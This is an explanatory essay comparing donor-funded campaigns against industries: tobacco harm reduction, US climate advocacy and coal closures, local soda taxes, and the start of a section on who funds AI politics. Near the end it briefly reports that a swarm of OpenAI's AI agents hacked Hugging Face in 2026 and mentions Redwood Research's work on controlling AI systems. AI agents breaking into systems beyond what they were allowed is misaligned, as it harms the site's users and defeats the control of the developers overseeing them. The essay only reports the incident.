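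Expose Tobacco's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026) found that Global Action to End Smoking (GAES) is still funded mainly by returns from investing Philip Morris's money. Its largest grantee in 2025 was Knowledge-Action-Change, a British organisation that promotes safer nicotine products and has received more than $13.5 million from GAES since 2017. Expose Tobacco is part of an industry watchdog that Bloomberg funds, but the figures come from a public tax filing.

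The company's money made the dissenters easier to dismiss. A scientist who thought that vaping saved lives could now expect to be asked who funded them, even if it was a university. The foundation's new contributions in 2025 came to $5,821, so researchers in poorer countries who share that view probably still have few large funders besides tobacco companies and the foundation.

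## Why did well-funded climate advocacy lose in Congress but help to close coal plants?

American climate donors backed two plans at about the same time. The first, for Congress to limit national carbon emissions, collapsed in the Senate in 2010. The second was to fight coal plants one at a time. By 2019, more than half of the coal units running in 2011 had closed, though cheap natural gas would have closed many of them anyway.

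*Design to Win* (California Environmental Associates, 2007) urged donors both to support a cap on emissions and to fight new coal plants. Six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, had paid consultants to work out how donors could do most to slow global warming, and the consultants questioned more than 150 experts. They gave high priority to the cap, which they expected to cause "a sea change that washes over the entire global economy". They wanted new coal plants stopped quickly because each would run for more than 50 years, and they listed a $16 million donor-funded fight against coal plants in the United States as a past success.

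Foundations were then giving about $210 million a year to fight climate change, and the consultants wanted about $600 million more. They got a good part of it when the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations pledged over $1.1 billion across five years to a new grant-maker called ClimateWorks, according to *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), a history of the campaign based on interviews with more than 75 people. Hewlett pledged $500 million of this, which it describes as the largest grant it had ever made. ClimateWorks also worked in China, India, Europe and Latin America, so only part of the money went towards an American law.

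### The bargain with business

Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies can trade the permits, so firms that can cut pollution cheaply sell them to firms that can't. Congress had used the method in 1990 against acid rain, and sulphur dioxide pollution fell by 64% at a fraction of the expected cost. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, had sponsored three climate bills. Environmentalists therefore thought cap and trade could win votes from both parties.

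Climate advocates also thought they needed companies on their side. In 2007 several large environmental groups and corporations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which had 32 members by the end of 2008, among them electric utilities, oil companies and carmakers. Its members spent thousands of hours in a Washington mediator's office negotiating a joint plan, which they published in January 2009. The companies expected a climate law and wanted to shape it. They also wanted to avoid regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had gained the power to regulate carbon dioxide without a new law.

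The plan gave companies many of their permits free, at least at first, although Barack Obama had promised during his campaign to make them pay for every one. The environmental groups kept making concessions because they needed a deal more than the companies did. Companies in USCAP could help write the bill while belonging to groups that opposed it, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute. But an environmental group that campaigned against the compromise would have wrecked the coalition.

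In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on one. Several attempts at a compromise failed, John McCain and other Republicans withdrew their support, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no version could get close to 60 votes.

### Did the climate campaign have less money?

Environmentalists mostly blamed the fossil fuel industry's money for the defeat in Congress. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet disagreed in *Climate Shift* (2011), arguing that environmental groups had narrowed the financial gap with their opponents and that the push for the bill "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history". He estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, against $259 million for conservative groups and industry associations.

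Nisbet's critics objected that he had counted the wrong things, and his financial comparison does change greatly depending on what is included. The sociologist Robert Brulle, whom Nisbet had asked to review the analysis, withdrew his name from it and helped with a rebuttal in Grist (2011).

| What is counted (2009 unless stated) | Supporters of the bill | Opponents | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
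| All work on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million | The share of each group's budget spent on climate is largely a guess |
| Lobbying, including allied companies | $229 million | $272 million | Covers lobbying on every issue, for example all of BP's |
| Lobbying, without the supporters' allied companies | $12.8 million | $272 million | Still covers everything the opponents lobbied on |
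| Lobbying by environmental groups and by the oil and gas industry | $22.4 million | $175 million | Covers every issue on both sides |
| Advertising | $47.7 million | $167 million | Some adverts had nothing to do with the bill |
| Independent election spending, 2010 | $7.2 million | $73 million | Campaigns covered many issues |

The first row matters least for a fight in Congress. Only 19% of the environmental groups' $394 million, roughly $75 million, was in organisations that could lobby without limit, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' money, or $173 million. In 2009 the Environmental Defense Fund spent $896,377 on lobbying and the Natural Resources Defense Council spent $768,037, small sums for two of the leading groups in the campaign. The rest of the movement's money paid for work such as policy papers, education and research.

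Nisbet was right that the climate movement was no longer poor. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) cites estimates that the coalition behind the bill spent nearly $100 million. *Has the green movement been a miserable flop?*, in The New Republic, accepts the complaint about BP's lobbying budget but says Nisbet still has a point about the groups' vast resources.

Nisbet also found that a donor's announcement could help the other side. Al Gore said in 2008 that his Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years. It spent $115 million in total in 2008 and 2009, including $34 million on advertising in 2009. A coal industry coalition used Gore's announcement to raise money from its own members, and increased its advertising budget to $31 million. The announcement provoked the matching response that the contest formula predicts, without the spending Gore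 had promised.

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) provides the best count of lobbying. Brulle searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "cap and trade" and "greenhouse", then counted each sector's spending as climate lobbying in proportion to the share of its reports that mentioned them. He estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate from 2000 to 2016. Fossil fuel companies, utilities, transport companies and general business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Environmental groups accounted for 3% of the total.

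The ten-to-one ratio doesn't compare the bill's opponents with its supporters, because utilities lobbied on both sides. Those that burned a lot of gas stood to gain from the bill and lobbied for it, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies may have supported the bill only as insurance in case a worse one passed. Brulle warned against sorting whole industries into two sides, and he didn't test whether the lobbying changed any votes.

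His figures do show that the industry spent more when it was threatened. Climate lobbying reached $362 million in 2009, when a law looked possible, and more than $700 million over that two-year Congress. By the 2015–16 Congress it had dropped to about $154 million. A donor who plans around an industry's spending in quiet years will badly underestimate what it can spend when a bill might pass.

Supporters of the climate bill were outspent throughout, so money doesn't explain why it passed the House but failed in the Senate. The bill needed a simple majority in the House but 60 votes in the Senate, where small coal and oil states have as many senators as California. This fits the broader evidence that spending predicts outcomes poorly and that defenders of existing policy have a large advantage.

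### Could an organised public have saved the bill?

In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) blamed the defeat on the strategy the donors had paid for. In her account, insiders wrote the bill while pollsters and advertisers tried to win vague public approval for it. The adverts promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" without saying what the law would do for a family. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it would cost each household up to $3,100 a year. A month before the House vote, only 24% of people in one poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

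The supporters' largest field campaign, Clean Energy Works, began only after the House vote. It reportedly had about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. When it began, the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement with about 900 local groups, was already shouting down Democrats at public meetings.

Skocpol contrasted this with Obama's health insurance law, which passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now had spent years building a network of unions and community groups. It pushed Democrats in Congress to finish passing the bill after they lost their sixtieth Senate seat that January. She argued that climate donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into experts and bargaining but had not built a comparable network.

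A rebuttal in Time pointed out that the health law was itself full of backroom deals with drug companies, insurers and individual senators. Skocpol's 145 pages contained no evidence that the grassroots coalition had changed any votes. On this view, the two bills had different outcomes because the White House could get all 60 Democratic senators to support health insurance, while several Democrats from coal and oil states would never have voted for a carbon cap.

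Skocpol has the better evidence on the companies. When the bill reached the Senate, USCAP's corporate members won over none of the Republicans they were supposed to deliver, and BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership in early 2010. Her case that an organised public would have succeeded is much weaker, because nobody tried it. She also rejected the idea that the bill had nearly passed, noting in a reply to her critics in Grist that more than two dozen Senate Democrats had voted in April 2009 for a measure that ruled out passing climate legislation with a simple majority. Those senators would have been hard for anyone to move in a year or two.

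She also wanted a different policy, "cap and dividend", under which the government would sell the permits and send most of the money to citizens as an annual cheque. Mike Tidwell, a climate organiser, told a 2013 symposium that even conservative Nebraska farmers understood that idea, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global* (2013). A dividend resembles a selective incentive for a whole country, except that people would get the cheque whether or not they had campaigned for it. It might not recruit many activists, but it would give voters something to lose if Congress repealed the law.

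The donors made the mistake worse by acting together. In 2008, five foundations supplied nearly half of all American foundation giving for the environment. Bartosiewicz and Miley found that when the main climate funders pooled their money, they drew groups into a plan that was already settled, though the groups might have found better ones themselves. USCAP never invited the wind and solar companies that stood to gain most from a cap on emissions.

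### Closing coal plants one hearing at a time

The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, had stayed out of USCAP and became more hostile to industry after the bill failed. Its Beyond Coal campaign had spent years blocking new coal plants. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg gave it $50 million to campaign against existing ones, and he later pledged $30 million more, according to the Sierra Club. By 2021 his foundation had put more than $174 million into the campaign.

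Beyond Coal worked mostly in state public utility commissions, which decide what electricity companies may charge. To keep an old coal plant running, a company often has to install expensive pollution controls, and it usually asks the commission to let it pass the cost on to customers. The campaign's lawyers intervened in these cases to argue that closing the plant and buying power elsewhere would be cheaper, and they brought experts to check the company's figures. Meanwhile, organisers pressed mayors and legislators, and other lawyers sued plants that broke pollution rules.

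An article republished by 3BL Media describes Beyond Coal's team of nearly 200 people winning "one dull hearing at a time", with unlikely allies from business and arguments based more on economics than ecology. Mary Anne Hitt, who ran the campaign, said that for decades only utilities, consumer advocates and large industrial customers had taken part in these hearings (Storrow, 2019, *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*).

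Utility commissions get very little public attention, so Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that business should have dominated them. Business often had, because nobody else could afford to take part. But the outcome of a hearing depends on evidence, and a donor can pay for lawyers and economists much more easily than win votes in the Senate. Business was also divided, since a factory owner who wants cheap electricity has no reason to pay for a utility's ageing plant.

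Losing in one state didn't end the coal campaign in the others, whereas one failure in the Senate ended the push for an emissions cap. Often it was the utility that needed official permission, so delay could help the campaign. The Sierra Club also already had members and branches across the country, so Bloomberg could add lawyers without having to build a base of supporters from scratch.

### How many plants would have closed anyway?

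By June 2019, 289 of the 530 coal units running in 2011 had closed, and coal's share of American electricity had fallen from 42% to about 25%. The campaign often cites the number of closures, but over the same years fracking produced large amounts of cheap gas, and the price of wind and solar power fell steeply. Hans Daniels, who runs a coal consultancy, told Storrow that gas had "put the dagger into the heart of coal".

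Several studies support him. Shipman (2018), in *Natural gas prices, not 'war on coal,' were key to coal power*, describes research that found that coal's share of generation fell from about 50% to 30% between 2008 and 2013 largely because of cheap gas and wind power rather than environmental regulation. Zakaria (2017), writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, reported that an Energy Department review also found that gas was the main cause of plant closures. Another study, summarised by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy (2016), found that federal limits on sulphur and nitrogen pollution added only about 1% to the cost of generating coal power.

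By contrast, a study described in The Conversation examined the 348 coal units that closed or switched to gas between January 2008 and September 2016. It found that being a Beyond Coal target shortened a unit's expected life by just over two years on average, more than any other factor examined. A 2015 federal rule on pollution that drifts across state lines shortened it by about 21 months and affected more units. Heavy use of renewable energy nearby shortened it by about 15 months. Low gas prices had no significant effect.

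These studies partly measure different things. Cheap gas makes a coal plant run for fewer hours, which immediately reduces coal's share of electricity. But the owner may still keep the plant open for years if a commission lets it charge customers for the cost. Leah Stokes, a political scientist, told Storrow that economics alone cannot change every state's power supply because utilities want to keep profiting from what they have already built. Gas could therefore explain most of the fall in coal power, while the campaign influenced when particular plants closed.

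The two-year estimate is probably too high. A sensible campaign picks plants that look likely to close, and a statistical model can adjust only for the plant weaknesses recorded in its data. The effects of regulation and the campaign are also hard to separate, because expensive pollution rules gave the campaign's lawyers their argument.

Bringing closures forward by even two years is a much smaller achievement than closing 289 units, because most of those units were old and would have shut fairly soon. Still, if the campaign did this for all 289, its $174 million works out at about $300,000 for each year that a unit didn't run. A small, old coal unit can emit several hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the money would have been well spent even if the true effect were a tenth as large.

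The campaign may have done more good by stopping new plants, which might each have run for 50 years. But cheap gas would have discouraged many of those too. According to Tierney (2023), the last large new American coal plant began operating in 2013.

The campaign also got money from coal's competitors. In 2012 the Sierra Club acknowledged that it had taken more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010 to fund its work against coal, mostly from the head of Chesapeake Energy, a large gas producer. A new director ended the arrangement before Bloomberg's first gift. Like Anthropic's money in AI politics, the gas money came from a business whose rivals the campaign would hurt. Gas is also a fossil fuel, and in 2019 Bloomberg announced a $500 million campaign that would oppose new gas plants too.

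### Tom Steyer's expensive election

Tom Steyer, a billionaire hedge fund founder, tried to make climate change a deciding issue in elections. In 2014 his super PAC, NextGen Climate, planned to spend up to $100 million, half of it from other donors. Other donors gave little, and Steyer put in about $74 million himself, more than any other publicly disclosed donor that year.

NextGen concentrated on seven races for senator or governor. Its candidates won three, in Michigan, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania, and lost in Colorado, Iowa, Florida and Maine. The Michigan and Pennsylvania candidates won by around ten points or more, so they probably didn't need the help. Republicans gained nine seats and took control of the Senate. In January 2015 the new Senate voted to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which Steyer had campaigned against, and only Obama's veto stopped it.

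Steyer's money may have had some effect even in a bad year for Democrats, since the Florida and Colorado races were close. But he had chosen an issue that voters cared about less than the economy or health care. Gene Karpinski of the League of Conservation Voters had said at the 2013 symposium that public support for climate action was "there, but it is not at the top of the list". Steyer also spent in general elections, where campaign contact persuades few people. Unlike Fairshake a decade later, he couldn't show other politicians that crossing him was dangerous, because most of the candidates he opposed won.

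### Did the 2022 climate law last?

Congress finally passed a major climate law in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, which put about $370 billion into energy and climate over ten years. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with no Republican votes, under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The decisive Democrat was Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, who had killed an earlier, larger version and then negotiated this one privately with the Democratic leader. The writer in Time had predicted that climate laws would pass in roughly this way.

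Unlike cap and trade, the Inflation Reduction Act mainly paid companies and households, through tax credits, to build wind and solar farms, make batteries, capture carbon and buy electric cars. In Wilson's terms, this moved climate policy from entrepreneurial to client politics, because the credits gave large benefits to particular companies. Supporters hoped that those companies would then defend the law. Most of the new factories were going to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits wholesale.

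The hope was only partly justified. In July 2025 President Trump signed a tax law that removed much of the 2022 act. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with the Republican vice-president breaking the tie, and the House vote was 218 to 214. Two more Republican votes against it would have defeated it in the House, but most of the Republicans who had defended the credits voted for it.

| Part of the 2022 law | After the 2025 law |
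|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Credits for home solar panels and insulation | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Credits for new wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Mostly kept into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Credit for capturing carbon | Kept |
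| Charge on leaked methane | Delayed until 2034 |

The parts of the law that survived had backers in both parties, and carbon capture also had the support of oil companies. Wind and solar had large industries behind them too, but Trump and many Republicans had made these energy sources a symbol of what they opposed. Concentrated interests defended their own tax credits fairly well but did little for the rest of the law.

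In 2017, Republicans fell one Senate vote short of removing parts of Obama's health law, which they had promised for years to repeal. Millions of people knew they would lose insurance. By contrast, about 3.4 million out of well over 100 million households claimed the 2022 law's home energy credits for 2023, and few other voters could have named anything the law had given them. Skocpol's argument for giving ordinary families a visible benefit therefore looks stronger as advice on keeping a law than as an explanation of why the 2010 bill failed.

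By late 2026 the deadline for starting wind and solar projects had passed, and developers who missed it must have their farms running by the end of 2027 to get the tax credits. In February 2026 the EPA also revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on car emissions. States and environmental groups sued.

The coal closures have lasted better, but the federal government has tried to slow new ones. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the Campbell plant in Michigan to keep running days before it was due to close. It has since renewed that order repeatedly and issued similar ones for other plants. A president can delay a planned closure this way, but bringing back a demolished plant is much harder.

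### What came of the attacks on climate donors?

Opponents of these campaigns have investigated the donors for more than a decade. In 2014 Republican staff on the Senate environment committee published a report claiming that a "Billionaire's Club" of wealthy donors and foundations controlled the environmental movement and had influence inside the EPA. Much of its material about grants came from public filings, and the report led to no new restrictions on the foundations.

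Later inquiries focused on foreign money. In 2017 two Republican congressmen asked the Treasury to investigate whether Russia was secretly funding American campaigns against fracking. They pointed to the Sea Change Foundation, one of the main funders of the push for cap and trade, which had received $23 million from Klein, a Bermuda company. Klein's lawyers denied that any of the money was Russian, and no charges followed. In 2018 another House committee asked whether the Natural Resources Defense Council should register as a foreign agent because of its work in China. The group never had to register, and the inquiry lapsed after Democrats won the House that November.

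A more serious dispute concerns donors' funding of climate lawsuits. Since 2017 many American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate damage. Sher Edling, a private law firm, represents many of them and will take a share of any winnings. It has received grants from a charitable fund that foundations pay into. Senator Ted Cruz and House Republicans have investigated this arrangement, arguing that tax-deductible gifts are subsidising a business and a political campaign in the courts. Supporters reply that a small county couldn't otherwise afford to sue ExxonMobil, which can deduct its own legal costs as a business expense.

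Bloomberg drew similar criticism for giving nearly $6 million to found a centre at New York University in 2017. The centre pays for lawyers to work on environmental cases inside state attorneys general's offices. These lawyers act with the state's authority while a private donor covers their salaries, much as his grants did for regulators abroad, and disclosing the arrangement doesn't remove that problem.

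Congressional scrutiny has not stopped climate lawsuits against oil companies. In 2016 a House committee subpoenaed environmental groups and two state attorneys general over their investigation of ExxonMobil. They refused to comply, and the committee didn't force them to. ExxonMobil won the New York case that came out of that investigation, but it won at trial in 2019, on the evidence about its accounts. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block Honolulu's case against several oil companies.

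The inquiries may have had more effect on donors who had not been accused of anything. In June 2025 Cruz chaired a Senate hearing on alleged Chinese funding of climate lawsuits. In August the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British charity and one of the world's largest climate funders, stopped making new grants to American groups. Congress had passed no law against such grants, but the foundation cited uncertainty about how the United States would treat foreign funders.

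## What happened when a donor matched industry spending on soda taxes?

Michael Bloomberg spent more than $10 million on advertising to save a soda tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, but the county repealed it. In Santa Cruz, California, the beverage industry spent at least 28 times as much as supporters of a soda tax and lost. These local fights come close to a controlled test of donor money because the same companies opposed similar taxes in several places, and Bloomberg funded the supporters in some of them.

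A typical soda tax charges distributors one or two cents for each ounce of sugary drink, and they usually pass at least part of it on to customers. At one cent an ounce, a 12-ounce can that sells for about $1 could cost 12 cents more. Drinks companies have a concentrated interest in stopping these taxes, while the benefits of better health and extra revenue are spread across the public.

### Did the side with more money win?

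By 2014 more than 30 American cities and states had tried and failed to tax sugary drinks, partly because of the soda industry's spending, according to KFF Health News' *Soda Tax Succeeds In Berkeley, Fizzles In San Francisco*. Richmond, California, failed in 2012. The activist site Daily Kos put the industry's spending there and in El Monte, another Californian city, at $3.8 million. Santa Cruz Local, a news site that has investigated the industry's campaigns, attributes much of the Richmond defeat to opposition from Black community leaders. The industry often argues that soda taxes fall hardest on poorer families.

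Berkeley passed the first American tax of this kind in 2014. Bloomberg gave more than $600,000 of the roughly $930,000 that the tax's supporters raised, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The table lists the main fights since 2012. Many of the figures come from reports published during the campaigns, so some totals are too low.

| Place and year | Industry spending | Supporters' spending | Result |
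|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond and El Monte, 2012 | $3.8 million in total | Far less | Voters rejected both taxes |
| San Francisco, 2014 | $9.1 million | Far less | About 55% in favour, but the tax needed two-thirds |
| Berkeley, 2014 | $2.4 million | $930,000 | Passed with 76% |
| Philadelphia, 2016 | At least $2.6 million | Bloomberg helped to pay for adverts | Passed by the city council |
| San Francisco, 2016 | $19 million | $9.5 million, mostly non-cash support | Passed with 62% |
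| Oakland, 2016 | At least $5.4 million | At least $4.7 million, from Bloomberg | Passed |
| Santa Fe, New Mexico, 2017 | Over $1 million | Over $1 million, mostly from Bloomberg | Rejected, with 58% against |
| Cook County, 2017 | $3.2 million on TV and radio, plus petitions and lobbying | Over $10 million, from Bloomberg | Repealed, 15 votes to 2 |
| Santa Cruz, 2024 | $2.8 million | Under $100,000 | Passed with 52% |

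Soda tax supporters won in Berkeley, San Francisco and Santa Cruz with much less money than the industry. Bloomberg nearly matched the industry in Oakland and won, but supporters lost in Santa Fe with comparable spending and in Cook County with more than $10 million.

Spending totals explain little about San Francisco's two soda tax votes. The industry spent $9.1 million there in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Country’s first soda tax passes* (2014), and $19 million in 2016, according to *The Untapped Power of Soda Taxes*. Support for the tax still rose from 55% to 62%, perhaps because its backers also had far more money the second time, or because a presidential election brings out different voters. But the voting rule decided both results. In California, a tax reserved for a particular purpose needs two-thirds of the vote, while a general tax needs only a majority. San Francisco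 proposed a reserved tax in 2014, which failed, and a general tax in 2016, which passed. Both would have passed under the majority rule and failed under the two-thirds rule.

Bloomberg's money probably helped most by allowing supporters to run a campaign at all. Their long run of defeats ended soon after they received substantial funding, which fits the contest formula's prediction that the first dollars help most. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2017), a health group that favours the taxes, credited Bloomberg, the American Heart Association and the billionaires John and Laura Arnold with a major role in the victories of 2016 and 2017.

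However, Bloomberg picked promising places. His adviser Howard Wolfson told NPR (2014) that "we look for a strong, locally led effort", so the campaigns Bloomberg funded were more likely than average to succeed even without his support.

Paarlberg, Mozaffarian and Micha (2017), in *Can U.S. local soda taxes continue to spread?*, concluded from the first seven local taxes that three things were necessary: Democratic dominance, outside money for supporters, and a suitable message. The message had to be about health in ballot campaigns and about revenue when persuading councils. Santa Fe is consistent with this, since supporters there asked voters for money for preschools and lost. But successful cases alone can't show how often taxes fail under the same conditions, and Cook County's tax failed despite outside money and Democratic dominance.

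Supporters of a soda tax in Santa Cruz later won with almost no money. They had a sympathetic city council and a decade of other cities' experience. The industry paid for adverts, mailers and canvassers, and one local activist told Santa Cruz Local that the industry's campaign had paid him $5,000 to oppose the tax, which he sincerely disliked. In November 2026 Berkeley's voters doubled their tax to two cents, with 76.3% in favour in early results, according to the campaign group Berkeley vs. Big Soda's *Berkeley Voters Approve Measure AA, Expanding Nation's First Sugary Drink Tax* (2026). The American Heart Association was the main funder of the Berkeley campaign, giving about $308,000, roughly half what Bloomberg gave in 2014.

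### Why did Cook County repeal its tax?

Cook County's soda tax passed only because the board's president, Toni Preckwinkle, broke a tie. The tax took effect on 2 August 2017, and the board voted to repeal it that October. Only two commissioners voted to keep it, so most of its original supporters must have abandoned it.

Sources disagree about which side spent more. The Chicago Tribune, quoted by MediaPost, reported that the industry spent more than $3.2 million on television and radio adverts and Bloomberg spent more than $10 million on advertising. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) called the two campaigns equally expensive, while Madsen (2020), in *Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes*, wrote that the industry had outspent and out-organised the tax's supporters. The Tribune's industry figure covers only broadcast adverts, but opponents also paid local people $11 an hour to collect signatures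 and lobbied individual commissioners, all of whom faced election the next year. The industry therefore spent more than $3.2 million in total, but probably not so much more that Bloomberg lost for lack of money.

The tax was hard to defend. In *The Sweetened Beverage Tax in Cook County, Illinois*, Chriqui, Sansone and Powell (2020) studied 321 documents and interviewed people involved. They found that supporters had treated a political fight as a public health campaign and had never settled whether the purpose was health or revenue. The county was counting on about $200 million a year to close a budget gap. It also taxed diet drinks, which made the health argument harder to believe. State law prevented the county from taxing distributors, so shops added the charge at the till, and customers saw it every time they bought a drink. All three major Chicago-area newspapers opposed the tax.

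Bloomberg's adverts may have backfired. Consumerist's *Chicago-Area Soda Tax Fails After Only A Few Months* (2017), drawing on the Tribune's reporting, said the adverts had turned some residents further against the tax. A Tribune columnist called those aimed at Black and Latino voters "insulting" and "condescending", according to Reason's *Chicago's Soda Tax Fizzles*. In the contest formula, the tailwind b was probably well below 1 in Cook County, so each of Bloomberg's dollars bought little. Some may have lowered b further by drawing attention to Bloomberg himself.

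Philadelphia's tax survived even though it also covered diet drinks and the mayor promoted it as a source of revenue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) noted that the tax is politically harder to repeal because distributors pay it and the money funds preschools, parks and libraries. Preckwinkle could warn of budget cuts, but few Cook County residents could point to anything new that their tax had funded.

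### How did the industry change the venue?

Winning city by city is slow, and a state can cancel every local win at once, a strategy cigarette companies had used against local smoking rules. Michigan barred local food and drink taxes in 2017, and Arizona and California followed in 2018. That November, Washington's voters approved a ban after drinks companies spent more than $20 million promoting it as a way to protect groceries from taxes. Oregon's voters rejected a similar measure the same day.

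California banned new local soda taxes under pressure from the industry. By 2017 soda companies had spent more than $40 million fighting local taxes in the state. They then put nearly $9 million behind a ballot initiative that would have required a two-thirds vote for all local taxes, including those that pay for police and roads, and offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed the ban. Governor Jerry Brown called the initiative "an abomination" and signed the ban in June 2018, as the California Court of Appeal's *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023) recounts.

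The Keep Groceries Affordable Act stops cities and counties from imposing new taxes on groceries, including soda, until 2031. The industry spent less than a quarter of what it had spent on local fights, and it was protected from new soda taxes in almost all of the state's 482 cities. Soda tax supporters had won locally by talking about soda, but in the legislature the ban's opponents had to choose between soda taxes and every other local tax. The deal didn't remove the threat to those other taxes for long, because other groups soon proposed a nearly identical initiative, which the state's supreme court took off the 2024 ballot.

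The ban was vulnerable because California's constitution gives charter cities, which govern themselves under their own charters, control over municipal affairs. To deter these cities from taxing soda, the act required the state to stop collecting all of a city's sales taxes if a court found that its soda tax conflicted with the ban but was a valid use of the city's constitutional powers.

The threat deterred cities for years without the state having to carry it out. A nonprofit in Stockton collected more than 6,000 signatures for a soda tax but gave up because the city risked losing sales tax revenue, which supplied about 35% of its general fund. Santa Cruz pulled a measure from its 2018 ballot and backed away from another in 2021. A Santa Cruz councillor and Cultiva La Salud, a health nonprofit, sued, and the industry's lawyers argued that nobody could challenge the penalty until a city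 had passed a tax. The appeal court rejected that argument in 2023 because it would let a state protect unconstitutional laws with penalties so severe that nobody would risk breaking them to bring a challenge. It struck down the penalty but did not rule on the ban itself.

Santa Cruz then passed its two-cent tax despite the ban, and the industry sued. On 29 June 2026 a Sacramento judge ruled for the city, Altenberg reports in Santa Cruz Local. The state can override a charter city only on matters of statewide concern, and the judge found that soda taxes are not one. The city expected an appeal, which could take years. It was still collecting the tax but holding the money until the case ended. Other charter cities were watching, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind the judges who would hear their cases. Counties and cities without charters can't use this defence.

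Berkeley's increase may face the same dispute. Santa Cruz Local reported that Berkeley could legally double its tax because the original tax was older than the ban. But Route Fifty's *Ballots in two cities aim to keep soda taxes from falling flat* (2024) explains that the act spared existing taxes only if cities did not raise them. If so, Berkeley, also a charter city, will need the argument that has so far succeeded for Santa Cruz.

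### Did people buy less soda?

The taxes reduced purchases, though by very different amounts. A review cited in *Impact of sugary drink taxes on beverage calories purchased* estimated that they cut grocery store sales by 15% on average, but some studies found no effect in Berkeley, San Francisco, Seattle or Oakland. Another review, *Associations between Governmental Policies to Improve the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Purchases*, reports a 9.6% fall in sales at Berkeley's supermarkets after a year. In Philadelphia, where the tax was higher and covered diet drinks, sales fell by 38% even after researchers allowed for people who shopped outside the city.

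Cook County provides the best evidence that the taxes caused these falls, because its tax was later repealed. While the tax was in force, purchases dropped by about 21%, allowing for cross-border shopping. *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold* (Powell and Leider, 2020) found that prices and sales both returned to their earlier levels after the repeal. *The Cook County Tax on Sweetened Beverages* (Lozano Rojas, Cawley and Frisvold, 2025) also found no sign that people had formed new habits. The industry therefore regained its earlier sales by winning the repeal.

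Effects on health are less certain, since people can get sugar from other food and diabetes takes years to develop. The Berkeley campaign cited a 2024 study in which the share of young people who were overweight or obese fell by 4.4% compared with similar cities. The taxes also cover few people. No American state has one, and no other large city passed one between Seattle's tax in 2017 and the Santa Cruz vote in 2024.

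### When does donor money work?

Together with the tobacco and climate campaigns, the soda fights suggest five conditions that help donors against an industry, though each condition has at least one case that doesn't fit it well. Because the conditions come from these same campaigns, a fair test needs a different one, such as the fight over AI.

| Condition | Prediction | Case that fits it worst |
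|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Donors win more often when voters can see the harm in their own lives. | Beyond Coal won obscure hearings mainly with arguments about the cost of electricity. |
| Friendly local venues | Donors win more often when they can choose places where voters or officials already lean their way. | Heavily Democratic Cook County repealed its tax by 15 votes to 2. |
| Divided or discredited industry | Donors win more often when companies disagree with one another or the public distrusts them. | Cap and trade failed in 2010 although some large utilities lobbied for it. |
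| A rule that enforces itself | Victories last longer when the rule works without constant effort from regulators or campaigners. | The 2022 clean-energy tax credits needed little policing, but Congress ended many of them early. |
| Protection from preemption | Local victories spread further when no higher government can override them. | American anti-smoking campaigners kept winning although many states had preempted local smoking rules. |

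## Who pays for each side of AI politics?

In the 2026 elections, super PACs that wanted stronger AI rules outspent industry-backed ones. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $44.4 million against $27.9 million by 6 November, from federal filings collected by Transformer. It is much harder to say how much of the $44.4 million was philanthropic, because some came from AI companies' own staff, some from unions and Democratic Party donors, and some from people who can stay anonymous.

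### The philanthropists

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is probably the world's largest funder of AI safety work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion in total and expects to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

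Most of that goes to other causes, such as global health and farm animals. About $336 million of the first $2.8 billion in its grant database, or 12%, went to AI safety. One recent grant gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. When a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that groups like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

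Coefficient has also started to raise money from other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that those besides her and Moskovitz provided over $200 million in 2025. Berger's comparisons with the Gates Foundation imply that Coefficient gave $800 million to $1 billion that year, so the newer donors supplied perhaps a fifth or a quarter of that total.

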